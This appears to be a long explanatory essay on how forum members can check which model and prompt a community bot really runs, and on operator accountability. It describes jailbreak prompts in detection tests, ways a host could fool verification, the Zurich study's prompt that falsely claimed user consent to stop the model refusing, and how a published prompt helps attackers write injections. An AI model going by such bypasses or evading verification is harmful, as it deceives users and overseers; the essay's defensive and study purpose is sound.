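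### One name, two routes

Replies can differ even when two services give the same model name and version. In a study posted on an online forum in June 2026, a single author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview through Google's own service and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same prompt. Eleven other models graded the replies. By their median, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. When the author later selected two routes within OpenRouter, both reported the same version string, but one complied far more often than the other.

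The behaviour also changed over time. By a stricter count, compliance under one dated version string was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and then 19% in runs spread over twelve days. With 100 requests, chance typically moves such a figure by about five percentage points, so it can't explain the whole fall. The served system can therefore change while its version string stays the same, and an outsider can't tell whether the weights, hidden instructions or filters were different. This was one person's test of one proprietary model with an unusual prompt, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

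### Testing for the prompt

The same methods can test the prompt if the checker gives it to the reference copy. A member would load the forum's model, add version 4 of the prompt, and compare the replies with the bot's. If they differ, she could try version 3 or no prompt at all and see which matches best. This might reveal an honest mistake, such as posting version 4 while the bot still runs on version 3. She would have to ask about copper, because version 4 added the shrimp line and replies about filters might be the same under both versions.

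To test whether their method could detect a hidden prompt, Zhu and colleagues gave two small models one of three well-known "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to make a model drop its safety rules. They varied the share of replies the prompt affected. Averaged over all these shares, their method's detection rate was between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the MMD test. But a jailbreak prompt gives the model a new character and changes nearly everything it writes, so it is about the easiest kind of hidden prompt to detect.

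An instruction that rarely applies is much harder to detect. Suppose somebody has added the line "If a member asks where to buy copper, recommend Brand X", and one question in a thousand is about buying copper. A test of 100 randomly chosen questions has a 90% chance of including none of them. Even if it includes one, a single odd reply among 100 is very unlikely to make the bot fail, given that Cai and colleagues hid an 8-bit model in one reply out of five. Miao and colleagues accordingly define a pass to mean only that they found no difference on the questions they asked.

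Members might still detect the extra line, because it is in the input for every question and can slightly change replies that have nothing to do with copper. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to a service's configuration made some models fail although the weights were the same. This sensitivity could expose a hidden line, but it could also lead members to mistake a harmless difference in settings for a swapped model.

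Members are more likely to find a difference if they guess what someone might want to hide and ask about that. For example, they could ask the bot and the reference copy 50 questions each about where to buy fish medicine. If Brand X appears in 30 of the bot's replies and two of the copy's, the difference is obvious without a formal test. If none of the bot's n replies shows a problem, members can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 3/n of questions of that kind. That result doesn't extend to other kinds of questions, and the test would miss an instruction triggered by a secret phrase.

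### Testing the aquarium bot

If the host sells access to the public, the forum's volunteers can start by opening their own account, requesting the named model and using the MMD test to compare it with a copy they run at home. This doesn't involve the bot, so the care guides and memory can't affect the result. But the test can't show whether the forum's account gets the same service as theirs, or what prompt the bot uses.

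To test the bot itself, the volunteers need more from the administrators than the post contains. The reference copy must have the same number format as the host's, or a 4-bit service running the disclosed model will fail when compared with a 16-bit copy. It also needs the same chat template, temperature and limit on reply length. The volunteers need the passages that the bot's search retrieved for each question, and must ask each question in a new conversation so that memory doesn't build up. The administrators could switch off search and memory for the test, but the result would not apply to the bot as members normally use it.

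For the rank-based test, the volunteers could take 100 old questions from the forum's archive and have several ordinary members send them, because a dishonest operator could give a known tester's account special treatment. The reference copy would need to generate 10,000 replies. At 30 tokens each, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, that is 300,000 tokens, which would take under six hours at 15 tokens a second. A member's gaming computer could therefore practically run the reference copy of a 14-billion-parameter model. For Mistral Large 4, the volunteers would need rented machines or a service they trust as the reference.

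How much a pass tells members depends on which swap they suspect. Suppose they think it equally likely that the host is honest and that it has made one particular swap. At the detection rates in the table above, a pass nearly rules out a swap to a model from another family. If the suspected swap is to the previous version of the same model, a pass raises the chance that the host is honest from 50% to about 80%. If it is to an 8-bit version, the chance rises to only 50.5%.

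Volunteers should also interpret a failed test carefully. If they run a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a bot that uses the disclosed model and prompt, they have a 46% chance of at least one failure in a year. Before accusing anyone, they should repeat the failed test with new questions and then check for ordinary causes, such as a missing space, a different temperature or an old prompt.

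A pass no longer applies once the administrators change the model, prompt, harness or host. A host can also invalidate it without notice by changing its software but not the version string. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own audit, which could not show that a service that passed would keep running the same model. The volunteers could repeat the test at irregular intervals and publish the date, questions and settings each time.

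Members without a reference copy can save the bot's replies to a fixed set of questions and compare them with a new batch a month later using the MMD test, which works on any two samples. This would detect many unannounced changes, but not whether the bot had been running on the wrong model since launch.

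## Can the operator prove what is running?

Members who compare replies can easily miss a swap to an 8-bit version of the model or an extra prompt line that rarely applies. The operator and the host can offer stronger evidence because they control the machines that produce the replies. The aquarium forum's administrators rent from a host, so they can provide most of this evidence only if the host cooperates.

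### What a published hash fixes

The easiest step is to publish hashes of the prompt and the weights. A common type of hash is 64 characters long regardless of file size, so a member can copy it into her own notes. If the administrators later delete the shrimp line and still call the text version 4, she can compute the hash of the new text and see that it differs, because nobody can feasibly write a second prompt with the same hash.

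An operator who wants to keep a prompt private can publish only its hash and reveal the text later, for example in a dispute. This is called a commitment, because the operator can no longer change the text unnoticed. The operator should add a long random string to the text before computing the hash. Without it, anyone could test likely prompts against the hash. When revealing the text, the operator should also reveal the string.

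Neither hash shows that the bot uses the file. The administrators could publish the hash of version 4 and run version 3. They could also copy the hash of the weights from the developer's page without ever possessing the weights.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation can connect a hash to a running machine. It needs a processor with a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and these hashes make up the measurement. The software in the protected area then creates a matching public and private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it.

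Next, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, using a key that the chip's maker vouches for. Before sending anything, the user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a public record of approved software. If both checks pass, it encrypts the message with the public key. This encryption prevents a dishonest host from using one genuine machine to produce the statements and another machine to read the messages.

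Apple uses this arrangement in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. In the design it published in 2024, Apple records a measurement of every software release in a public log that it can add to but can't edit without detection. The user's device encrypts requests only for servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple also releases the software for outside researchers to inspect, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does.

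Cai and colleagues considered attestation stronger than software tests. In a later version of their paper, they evaluated it for language models and found "only a modest performance overhead". But attestation depends on hosts choosing to offer it.

A forum bot is harder to attest than a phone's assistant. Members of the aquarium forum type into a web page, and the harness passes their questions to the host, so the harness would check the host's statement. This would give the administrators evidence about the host, but members would have only the administrators' word for it. To convince members, the administrators could also run the harness in protected hardware and have it sign each reply with a key named in its attestation.

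The measurement also has to cover the right files. If the measured software loads whatever weights and prompt are on the disk, the measurement doesn't identify them, so the software must check their hashes as it loads them. Memory changes after the machine starts, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions, so a measurement taken at startup doesn't stay accurate for either.

Members would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the software. Attestation also ties a provider to particular processors, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on a competing method. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the guarantees of such hardware "may not always hold in practice". Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to the machine, as the host has, can defeat its protection. Attestation is therefore more reliable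 against a careless host or a remote intruder than against a determined company that owns the machine.

### Why the same input can give different replies

A checker without special hardware could rerun the computation and see whether the reply is the same. But rounding can change even an honest host's replies, as the comparisons with reference copies showed. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

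Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the host is handling. Different splits can give slightly different totals, which can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different replies.

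Engineers have since shown they can remove much of this variation with routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the host is handling. With these routines, the same model, software and type of processor produce identical results, so a checker with the host's setup can rerun a reply and require an exact match. Volunteers with gaming computers rarely have that setup, so they need a check that allows for small differences.

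### Recomputing some of the replies

Karvonen and colleagues designed such a check, called Token-DiFR. The host and the checker agree on a seed, a number from which software can generate the same "random" numbers each time. For each token $i$ that could come next, the software adds one of these numbers, $g_i$, to the score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

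As before, $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. Over many seeds, this method picks each token with its usual probability, but the same seed always gives the same choice. Suppose "No" has a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives 0.3 for "No" and 0.9 for "Yes". The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the bot should begin with "No". If it begins with "Yes", the checker records a gap of 0.4. Rounding differences cause a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones.

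The checker can feed the whole reply through a reference copy at once, which is faster than generating it token by token. In the team's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method separated a 4-bit version from the disclosed model with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, far less text than the 250 replies from each side in the MMD results above. When the host and the checker used different types of processor, the test needed up to a few thousand tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. For a larger Qwen model, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 remained hard to detect.

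Token-DiFR adds no work for the host beyond using the agreed seed. Volunteers can use it without agreeing on a seed if they set the temperature to zero, because the random numbers then have no effect. For a live bot at a normal temperature, someone other than the host should choose the seed, so that the host can't try many seeds and keep the reply it likes best.

Other methods require the host to send a fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. TOPLOC, for example, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, and a checker with the weights recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC allows too much variation to catch small changes such as quantization. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens with an AUROC above 0.999. It also needed 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints, which typically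 add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

A fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. A host could write "Buy Brand X" itself, run that sentence through the genuine weights and send a perfect fingerprint. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, because it checks whether the model would have chosen those words.

The company LambdaClass and researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems have proposed CommitLLM, a related protocol for open-weight models. It combines commitments with later audits and lets the host keep using its normal graphics processors.

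For all these methods, the administrators would have to give the checker the model's full input, including any notes from memory about other members.

### Checking the arithmetic without repeating it

A checker can also verify a calculation without redoing it. Most of a model's computing time goes into multiplying grids of numbers by lists of numbers. Suppose the host multiplies a grid $M$ by a list $x$ and claims that the result is $y$. In a check known as Freivalds' algorithm, the checker picks a list of random numbers $r$ and tests whether

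$$(r^{\top}M)\,x = r^{\top}y$$

For example, let the rows of $M$ be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let $x$ be (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39). If the checker picks $r$ = (2, 7), the left side is 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307, and the right side is 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307. If the host had claimed (17, 40), the right side would be 314. A host that doesn't know $r$ can pass the check with a wrong result only by luck, and the chance is at most about one in two billion if each random number has about two billion possible values.

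Computing $r^{\top}M$ takes as long as the original multiplication, so this alone saves no time. Merbaum and colleagues solve this by encoding each grid in advance. The code spreads any error in the result over many places, so the checker needs to look at only a few of them at random. The host does the large multiplications, and the user's computer checks them and does the remaining steps itself.

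With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics card generated 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, a model it couldn't have run alone. The host did almost no extra work. But it has to send many intermediate results, so the test used a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On the aquarium forum, the administrators' server would take the laptop's role. The administrators could then verify the host with little computing power, but members would still depend on the administrators.

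### Cryptographic proofs of a whole reply

A cryptographic proof is a file that anyone can check later. It shows that weights matching a specific commitment produced a given output from a given input. In outline, the host commits to the intermediate numbers of the computation, and the checker tests random combinations of the equations those numbers must satisfy. The host derives the random choices from hashes of its own commitments, so it can't choose them to its advantage.

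These equations usually require whole numbers, so the host has to run a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic. Integer sums come out the same in any order, which also removes the rounding problem. However, the integer model differs slightly from the one the developer released.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for very large models built with help from researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for the same Llama 4 model. On one Nvidia H100 processor, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a computer without a graphics processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary serving.

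This is still much faster than an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But the 110 tokens a second are mostly input, because FlashProve by default proves only one generated token per request. It also reaches that speed by handling 24 requests together, so a batch with 1,024 tokens per request takes about 223 seconds (24 × 1,024 / 110). FlashProve can instead check every token of a reply, but under a looser rule.

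A host that serves the ordinary model also can't expect its replies to pass the strict check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's top choices and found that none matched at every position.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Hiding the weights is useful to companies with proprietary models but not to a forum whose bot runs on weights anyone can download. The 1,024-token limit is a bigger problem, because the average commercial prompt in Lin and colleagues' audit was already about seven times that long by late 2025, assuming four characters per token.

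*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that suits open-weight models better. Anyone can compute the model's fingerprint, called a commitment, from the downloaded weights, so members don't need to get it from the host. A proof covers every token of the reply, the point where it stopped, and any random sampling, with a seed that depends on a number from the user. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one graphics processor proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving 20 of the aquarium bot's replies a day, at 4,096 tokens each including input, would cost about $470 a year.

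Each proof is about 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The integer version also predicts text somewhat worse than the original, and its top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics. These are Solberg's own measurements, and members would need to test whether the integer version behaves like the original.

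Some systems need less computation because they check only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals a sampled path through the network for checking, instead of proving every step. The method commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for an older system's full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. But an error outside the sampled path could escape the check.

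Song's system also checks samples, but it uses ordinary arithmetic and commits to much more, including hidden prompts, chat templates and the sampling rule. With its default settings, however, a host could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, so it could change "No" to "Yes" in the copper answer by replacing a single token. Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Stricter settings need more samples and cost more, and they still would not reliably catch one changed word in a long reply.

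A proof of the whole reply can reveal a hidden instruction if members can see the full input. Suppose the bot recommends Brand X because somebody secretly added a line to the prompt. Members can read the line if the operator shows them the real input. If the operator shows them a copy without the line, the host can produce a valid proof for that copy only if the model would have given the same reply to it.

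The proof ties the reply to the text of the input but doesn't show where that text came from. An operator could insert a false memory note or an invented search result, and the proof would still be valid. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results. The proof also doesn't cover what the harness does afterwards, so it can show that the model output a request to remove a post, but not whether the harness removed it.

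Members must also trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove properties of its protocol and of a slow reference checker. Those proofs don't cover the fast checker, though it agreed with the slow one in every test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code match exactly.

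### Options for the aquarium bot

| Method | What it ties to the bot's replies | Cost | Remaining trust | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Nothing; they only fix the prompt and weights files | Almost none | Operator and host must use those files | Any operator can do it |
| Hardware attestation | Weights, prompt and harness, if the hardware measures all three; not later memory or the truth of tool results | Modest slowdown | Chip maker, software inspectors, people with access to the machine | Apple uses it; the forum needs a host that offers it |
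| Token-DiFR | Weights, number format, sampling and the input shown to the checker | No extra work for the host; volunteers rerun some replies | Operator must supply the true input; members must trust the volunteers | Public code for open-weight models |
| Merbaum and colleagues' method | Weights and the input from the harness | Little for the host; a fast connection | Administrators, who run the check | Research prototype |
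| FlashProve | Weights and visible input; one generated token by default | 72–94 times the processor time of serving | Source of the model's fingerprint, checking program | Research prototype, 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Weights, visible input, full reply and sampling | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Checking program, origin of the input | Public code, tested on three Qwen models |

The administrators could publish the hashes today. If their model is small enough for volunteers to run, Token-DiFR is the most practical next step because it needs no new hardware and little help from the host. Sable would give members evidence they could check without running the model, but the host would have to switch to the integer version.

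### A valid proof of a harmful reply

Suppose the forum adopts Sable, and the bot tells the member with the spotted fish to go ahead with the copper. She checks the proof and finds it valid, so the host did the computation correctly. The advice can still kill her shrimp. In the earlier example, the bot began with "Yes" 1.8% of the time even with the shrimp line in its prompt, and the agreed seed can lead to one of those answers.

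The proof would still be valid if the search had returned a care guide recommending copper, or if the genuine weights contained a backdoor. It would let her rule out a swapped model, so the administrators could no longer blame the host for that. To find out why the bot gave that answer, she would have to read the input and test the model with and without the parts she suspects.

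## Does disclosure make the operator answerable to the community?

Suppose the member does this and finds the fault. In the help section, she posts version 4 of the prompt, a valid proof for the reply, and tests on her own copy in which the model fails to follow the shrimp line about 2% of the time. The administrators gave her much of this evidence by publishing the prompt and the model's name, but they never promised to answer her. They may apologise and fix the bot, or they may not reply.

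### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complains that "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", used for openness, fairness and good government in general. Writing about European institutions, he defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, the other can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. The second party can be a parliament, a court or a single journalist. For a community-deployed agent, it would be the members or people who act for them.

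Bovens splits this definition into seven elements. The aquarium administrators' post satisfies few of them.

| Element | What the post provides |
|---|---|
| An actor, and somebody it answers to | Only if the post names who runs the bot |
| An obligation | None; the administrators can stop publishing whenever they like |
| Explanation and justification | The instructions, but not the reasons for them |
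| Conduct | What the administrators told the bot to do, not what it did |
| Questions | Nothing, unless somebody undertakes to reply |
| Judgement | Members can judge the wording |
| Possible consequences | Embarrassment, or members leaving |

Without the disclosure in the first row, the others may not make an operator answerable. Scott Shambaugh could read the agent MJ Rathbun's instructions, but he couldn't hold its operator to them because the operator stayed anonymous.

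Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens keeps them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the person who investigates doesn't have to impose them. In many countries an ombudsman can expose a failure but has to leave it to parliament to press for a change. A community could divide the work in the same way, with one member who looks into complaints and a moderator who can suspend the bot.

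Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and participation, which people often confuse with it. Transparency supplies information, but nobody in particular has to examine it. Participation lets people influence a decision beforehand, whereas accountability mostly concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism. An operator who publishes prompts voluntarily may well have the virtue, but members find out whether they have the mechanism when the operator doesn't want to answer.

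### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions both steps of a common argument for transparency, that observing a system produces insight and that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it. It sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, several of which apply to published prompts. Exposure changes little if the people exposed feel no shame and nobody else has the power to act. Openness also leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and decide what it means for them. An organisation can also publish so much that readers miss the important part, which is a real possibility with ten-page prompts.

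They would rather examine how the people, rules and machines in a system act together than look only at its internal workings. For the aquarium bot, this means asking who chose the care guides and who reads the complaints, as well as what the prompt contains.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that most members don't need to read a prompt, because a few curious people can investigate for everyone else, as a few journalists do with company accounts. For example, X users found a line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, and xAI removed it.

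This answers the objection about the burden on individuals better than the objection about power. xAI had a reputation to protect and a large audience watching, while the anonymous operator of a coding agent may have neither. A forum with two hundred members may have nobody who enjoys reading prompts, and even if it does, that reader's findings have to reach someone who can act on them. The reply is therefore a good reason to publish prompts, but it doesn't show that publishing them is enough.

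### What 109 users wanted

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users on what they would want to know and control about system prompts. The questions concerned general chatbots, not community agents. Participants first read an explanation of system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI. They divided 100 points among possible benefits and risks, then ticked reasons for and against transparency from two matching lists of ten. They also saw mock-ups of a chat window showing where information about the prompt might appear, such as at first use or after an update.

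About 68% of respondents definitely wanted some transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. The most common reason for wanting it was trust, followed by learning what the system can and cannot do. More than half saw no personal reason against transparency, but 72.5% accepted that publishing prompts creates security risks.

The 21% are perhaps the most informative group. Some wanted to see the prompt when an AI handles sensitive data or gives legal, medical or financial advice. Others would look when something had gone wrong, or when the AI refused a harmless request. The member with the spotted fish is in this position, and she needs the prompt that was in use on the evening she asked, which may no longer be the one at the top of the help section.

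Participants disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Across all the moments when the survey offered information, they chose the complete prompt 27% of the time and a summary 23% of the time. About 60% wanted the information at first use, 55% wanted it after system updates, and 55% wanted it in the settings.

Nearly 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. More people preferred to state their preferences (20%) or choose from ready-made options (15%). One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" for fear of making its output worse. These answers don't transfer easily to a shared bot. In a private chat, a user who asks for shorter replies changes only her own conversations. If she makes the same change to the aquarium bot, everybody gets shorter replies, and the bot may drop the shrimp warning.

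### Who reads published prompts?

Participants could support transparency in the survey without giving anything up, and they had just spent several minutes reading about prompts. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour.

There is little evidence on whether people read disclosed prompts. On 2 July 2025 the most popular GitHub collection of leaked prompts had 65,900 stars, and four others had between 7,300 and 11,500 each. A star is a one-click bookmark, so it doesn't show that anyone read the files, and many of those who clicked were probably programmers looking for examples for their own prompts. The Grok episodes and the audit of 88 products are better evidence because readers found particular lines and objected to them, but those readers were enthusiasts and researchers. No published figure seems to exist for how many ordinary users open Anthropic's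 archive, let alone a pinned prompt on a small server.

Neumann and colleagues cite research finding that most users never change a system's default settings, and a prompt filed in a settings menu may go unread for the same reason. A community probably gets more out of its prompt if members read it as part of a task, such as approving a change.

### Botender: voting on the instructions

Kuo and colleagues built Botender around such a task. A Discord bot made with it has a list of jobs, each with a trigger that describes in ordinary language when the bot should act and an action that describes what it should do. Members with permission can propose a new job or a change to an existing one. The tool then opens a discussion thread on the server and shows how the changed bot would reply to a set of test messages, and members vote on whether each reply is good. It reruns the saved tests after every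 edit so members can see whether fixing one case has broken another.

By default, a change can go live once three members have voted for it, and everyone can see the history of edits. When the live bot replies, Discord displays the name of the job that triggered it. A member who dislikes a reply therefore knows which instruction to look up, whereas with one long prompt she could only guess.

The test messages are the most original part. One chain of language-model steps looks for ambiguous phrases, such as "inappropriate language". A second looks for wording that is too narrow, such as a list of banned words. A third looks for effects on the community, such as rules so strict that people stop taking part. Each chain writes a message meant to expose the problem, sends it to the bot, and keeps the example only if the bot's reply shows the problem. A final step picks five examples. With the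 aquarium prompt, the second chain might produce a question that uses a medicine's brand name without mentioning copper.

Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people with experience of online communities to test whether these examples are better than ordinary ones. Each person read one of nine bot prompts and compared five of Botender's examples with five standard test cases, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the prompt. The difference was smaller when they rated examples one at a time. Botender's examples averaged 4.1 for showing room for improvement, compared with 3.5 for the standard ones, and 3.9 for likely disagreement among members, compared with 3.2. The experiment did not test whether seeing the examples would have helped people write prompts that made a better bot.

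### Five days on six servers

The team then ran Botender for five days on six Discord servers, which ranged from a group of five friends to a student organisation with 429 members. The 31 participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 jobs, including one that shared a link to a band's merchandise and one that played a cowboy who calms angry members as if they were horses. Participants said they were responding to a specific test case in 59% of edits and to a general concern in 37%.

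The examples changed some decisions because members saw things in the bot's output that they had not been able to judge from the instruction. One group was uneasy about a job that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing that the replies were respectful. Another group hesitated over a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings.

Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender, but each had received $100 and agreed to create or edit at least one proposal a day. The number of proposals is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because participants had to make at least 155 contributions over the five days. The number of jobs is better evidence, because the groups had to produce only 18 in total and produced nearly four times as many.

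The trial shows that people without programming experience can write, test and vote on a bot's instructions. Five days is too short to show whether they would continue without payment, or whether anybody would notice the bot's replies slowly getting worse. Only six of the 429 members of the largest server took part, and nobody asked the others what they thought of the bot. The bots could do little harm, since they answered one message at a time, kept no memory and could not remove posts.

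In Bovens's terms, Botender mainly supports participation. Members shape the bot before it acts, but the tool does not require anyone to explain a bad reply afterwards. It also preserves administrators' existing power. Only they can install it on a server, and they can set the required number of votes to one and keep the editing rights for themselves. The only participant who did not want to continue had administrative rights and wanted to remove jobs without waiting for others to vote.

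### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have worked alongside bots for more than twenty years, mostly conventional programs rather than language models. The English edition's bot policy comes much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. Before running a bot, the operator normally has to describe its task in public and get permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, which often asks for a short trial first. The bot edits from its own account, whose page must identify the operator. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits and must answer questions about them and repair any damage. If a bot malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, an administrator can block it.

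Wikipedia's bot policy encourages operators to publish their source code but doesn't require it. Other editors can judge a bot by its edits without seeing the code, because the site's software records every edit, with the time, the account and the text before and after. They can usually undo a bot's mistakes with a click.

Parts of this would work less well for a language-model agent. If all 50 edits in a trial are good, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, by the same rule as for clean tests of the aquarium bot. With a conventional program, reviewers can often infer from a few cases how it will handle the rest, but a model may handle the next case quite differently. A forum also cannot undo bad advice after a member has put the medicine in the tank.

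Wikipedia's system can also miss some harms. Kuo and colleagues cite research finding that bots written by patrollers to undo vandalism unintentionally discouraged new contributors. An administrator could have reviewed those reversals one by one and found most of them reasonable. A complaints page would have understated the problem, because the newcomers who gave up were unlikely to know they could complain. To measure it, somebody would have had to count how many newcomers stayed.

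### The Zurich experiment on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write well over a thousand comments there and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary members'. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told nobody in the community until they had finished. They then wrote to the moderators, who informed the members in April 2025.

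The moderators also published the names of accounts that the researchers had used, so members could read what the bots had written. Some bots had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers had used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts so that the bot could tailor its argument.

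The prompts became public afterwards. In one, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably did this to keep the model from refusing. Nobody could have discovered this instruction from the comments. It is evidence about the operators' conduct more than the bots' behaviour, and it made the researchers' claim to have taken ethical care much harder to defend.

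The prompts would have been far less useful without the account names. A member needed a record of what the accounts had posted, not just the prompts, to find out whether she had argued with a bot and what it had told her about itself.

The operators faced consequences because they belonged to an institution. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The researchers did not give their names to the public, but the university knew who they were. MJ Rathbun's operator did not belong to such an institution, and Shambaugh had nowhere comparable to complain.

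All of this came too late to help the people who had already confided in fictional personas. Under an approval rule like Wikipedia's, the researchers would have had to ask the moderators first, and the moderators would almost certainly have refused, because their rules already banned such comments.

### What has to accompany disclosure

To be answerable, an operator must be identifiable, though not necessarily by legal name. Many Wikipedia operators use pseudonyms, but their accounts have years of history and they would lose something if an administrator blocked them. On a Discord server, the moderators could keep the operator's real name and contact details in confidence. If the operator uses a throwaway account, members have nobody to hold responsible.

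Members also need to see changes announced where they normally talk. Neumann and colleagues propose a change log that records what changed, when, why and on whose authority, along with the expected effects and a plan for reversing the change. A history of the text alone doesn't include the reasons. If the shrimp line disappears, members should be able to learn whether the administrators wanted shorter replies or had found a sponsor. For a community bot, the log should also cover changes of model, host, harness and retrieved documents.

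An action log would record what the agent did, whereas a change log covers its instructions. Each entry would give the time, the post or message affected, any tool call and its result, the prompt and model versions in use, and whether a person approved the action. The log can leave out most of what members wrote, or show a member only the entries about her own messages. It is more convincing if the operator can't quietly edit it. Wikipedia keeps the record in its own software, which the bot operator doesn't control. A small forum could publish a hash of the log each night to expose later changes.

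Complaints need to reach somebody other than the operator. On the aquarium forum, the administrators also run the bot, so a member who complains to them is asking them to judge themselves. The administrators could ask two long-standing members to hear complaints and publish the outcomes, and could agree to reply within a week. Neumann and colleagues also call for redress when a prompt causes harm, which on a forum might mean a public correction and a warning to everyone who received the same advice.

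A server's moderators can remove a bot's access in seconds, and a project's maintainers can block an agent's account from their repository, but neither can stop the agent from publishing elsewhere. Only the operator or the host can shut it down, which is another reason to know who they are.

A community should be able to stop a bot's job more easily than it can add one. Botender's default threshold of three votes is sensible for adding a job, but if removing one takes as many, a harmful job stays live while people find time to vote. The administrator who disliked this had a point about emergencies. One trusted member could be allowed to pause the bot, and the community could then vote on whether to restart it.

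With these arrangements, a moderator would pause the bot on the evening the member complained about the copper. The action log would show that version 4 was in use and that the search had returned a care guide recommending copper. The administrators would have to explain how that guide got into the collection. They would remove it, warn the other members who received the same passage and record the change. They could do nearly all of this with a secret prompt, as Wikipedia's operators can with unpublished code, but the member would then have to take their word that they had told the bot to mention shrimp.

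## What does disclosure cost?

The aquarium forum's administrators might have reasons to hide version 4 of the prompt. Reading it may help an attacker manipulate the bot or a spammer evade its rules. A rival forum could copy it, and it might contain facts about members. In their study of users' views, Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can be a legitimate way to prevent attacks, protect proprietary methods and stop users from getting round safeguards.

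### Does a published prompt help attackers?

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Knowing the operator's prompt can help an attacker write such text. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers risky questions in detail once the user has established an "educational context", so anyone who has read that rule knows to claim an educational purpose.

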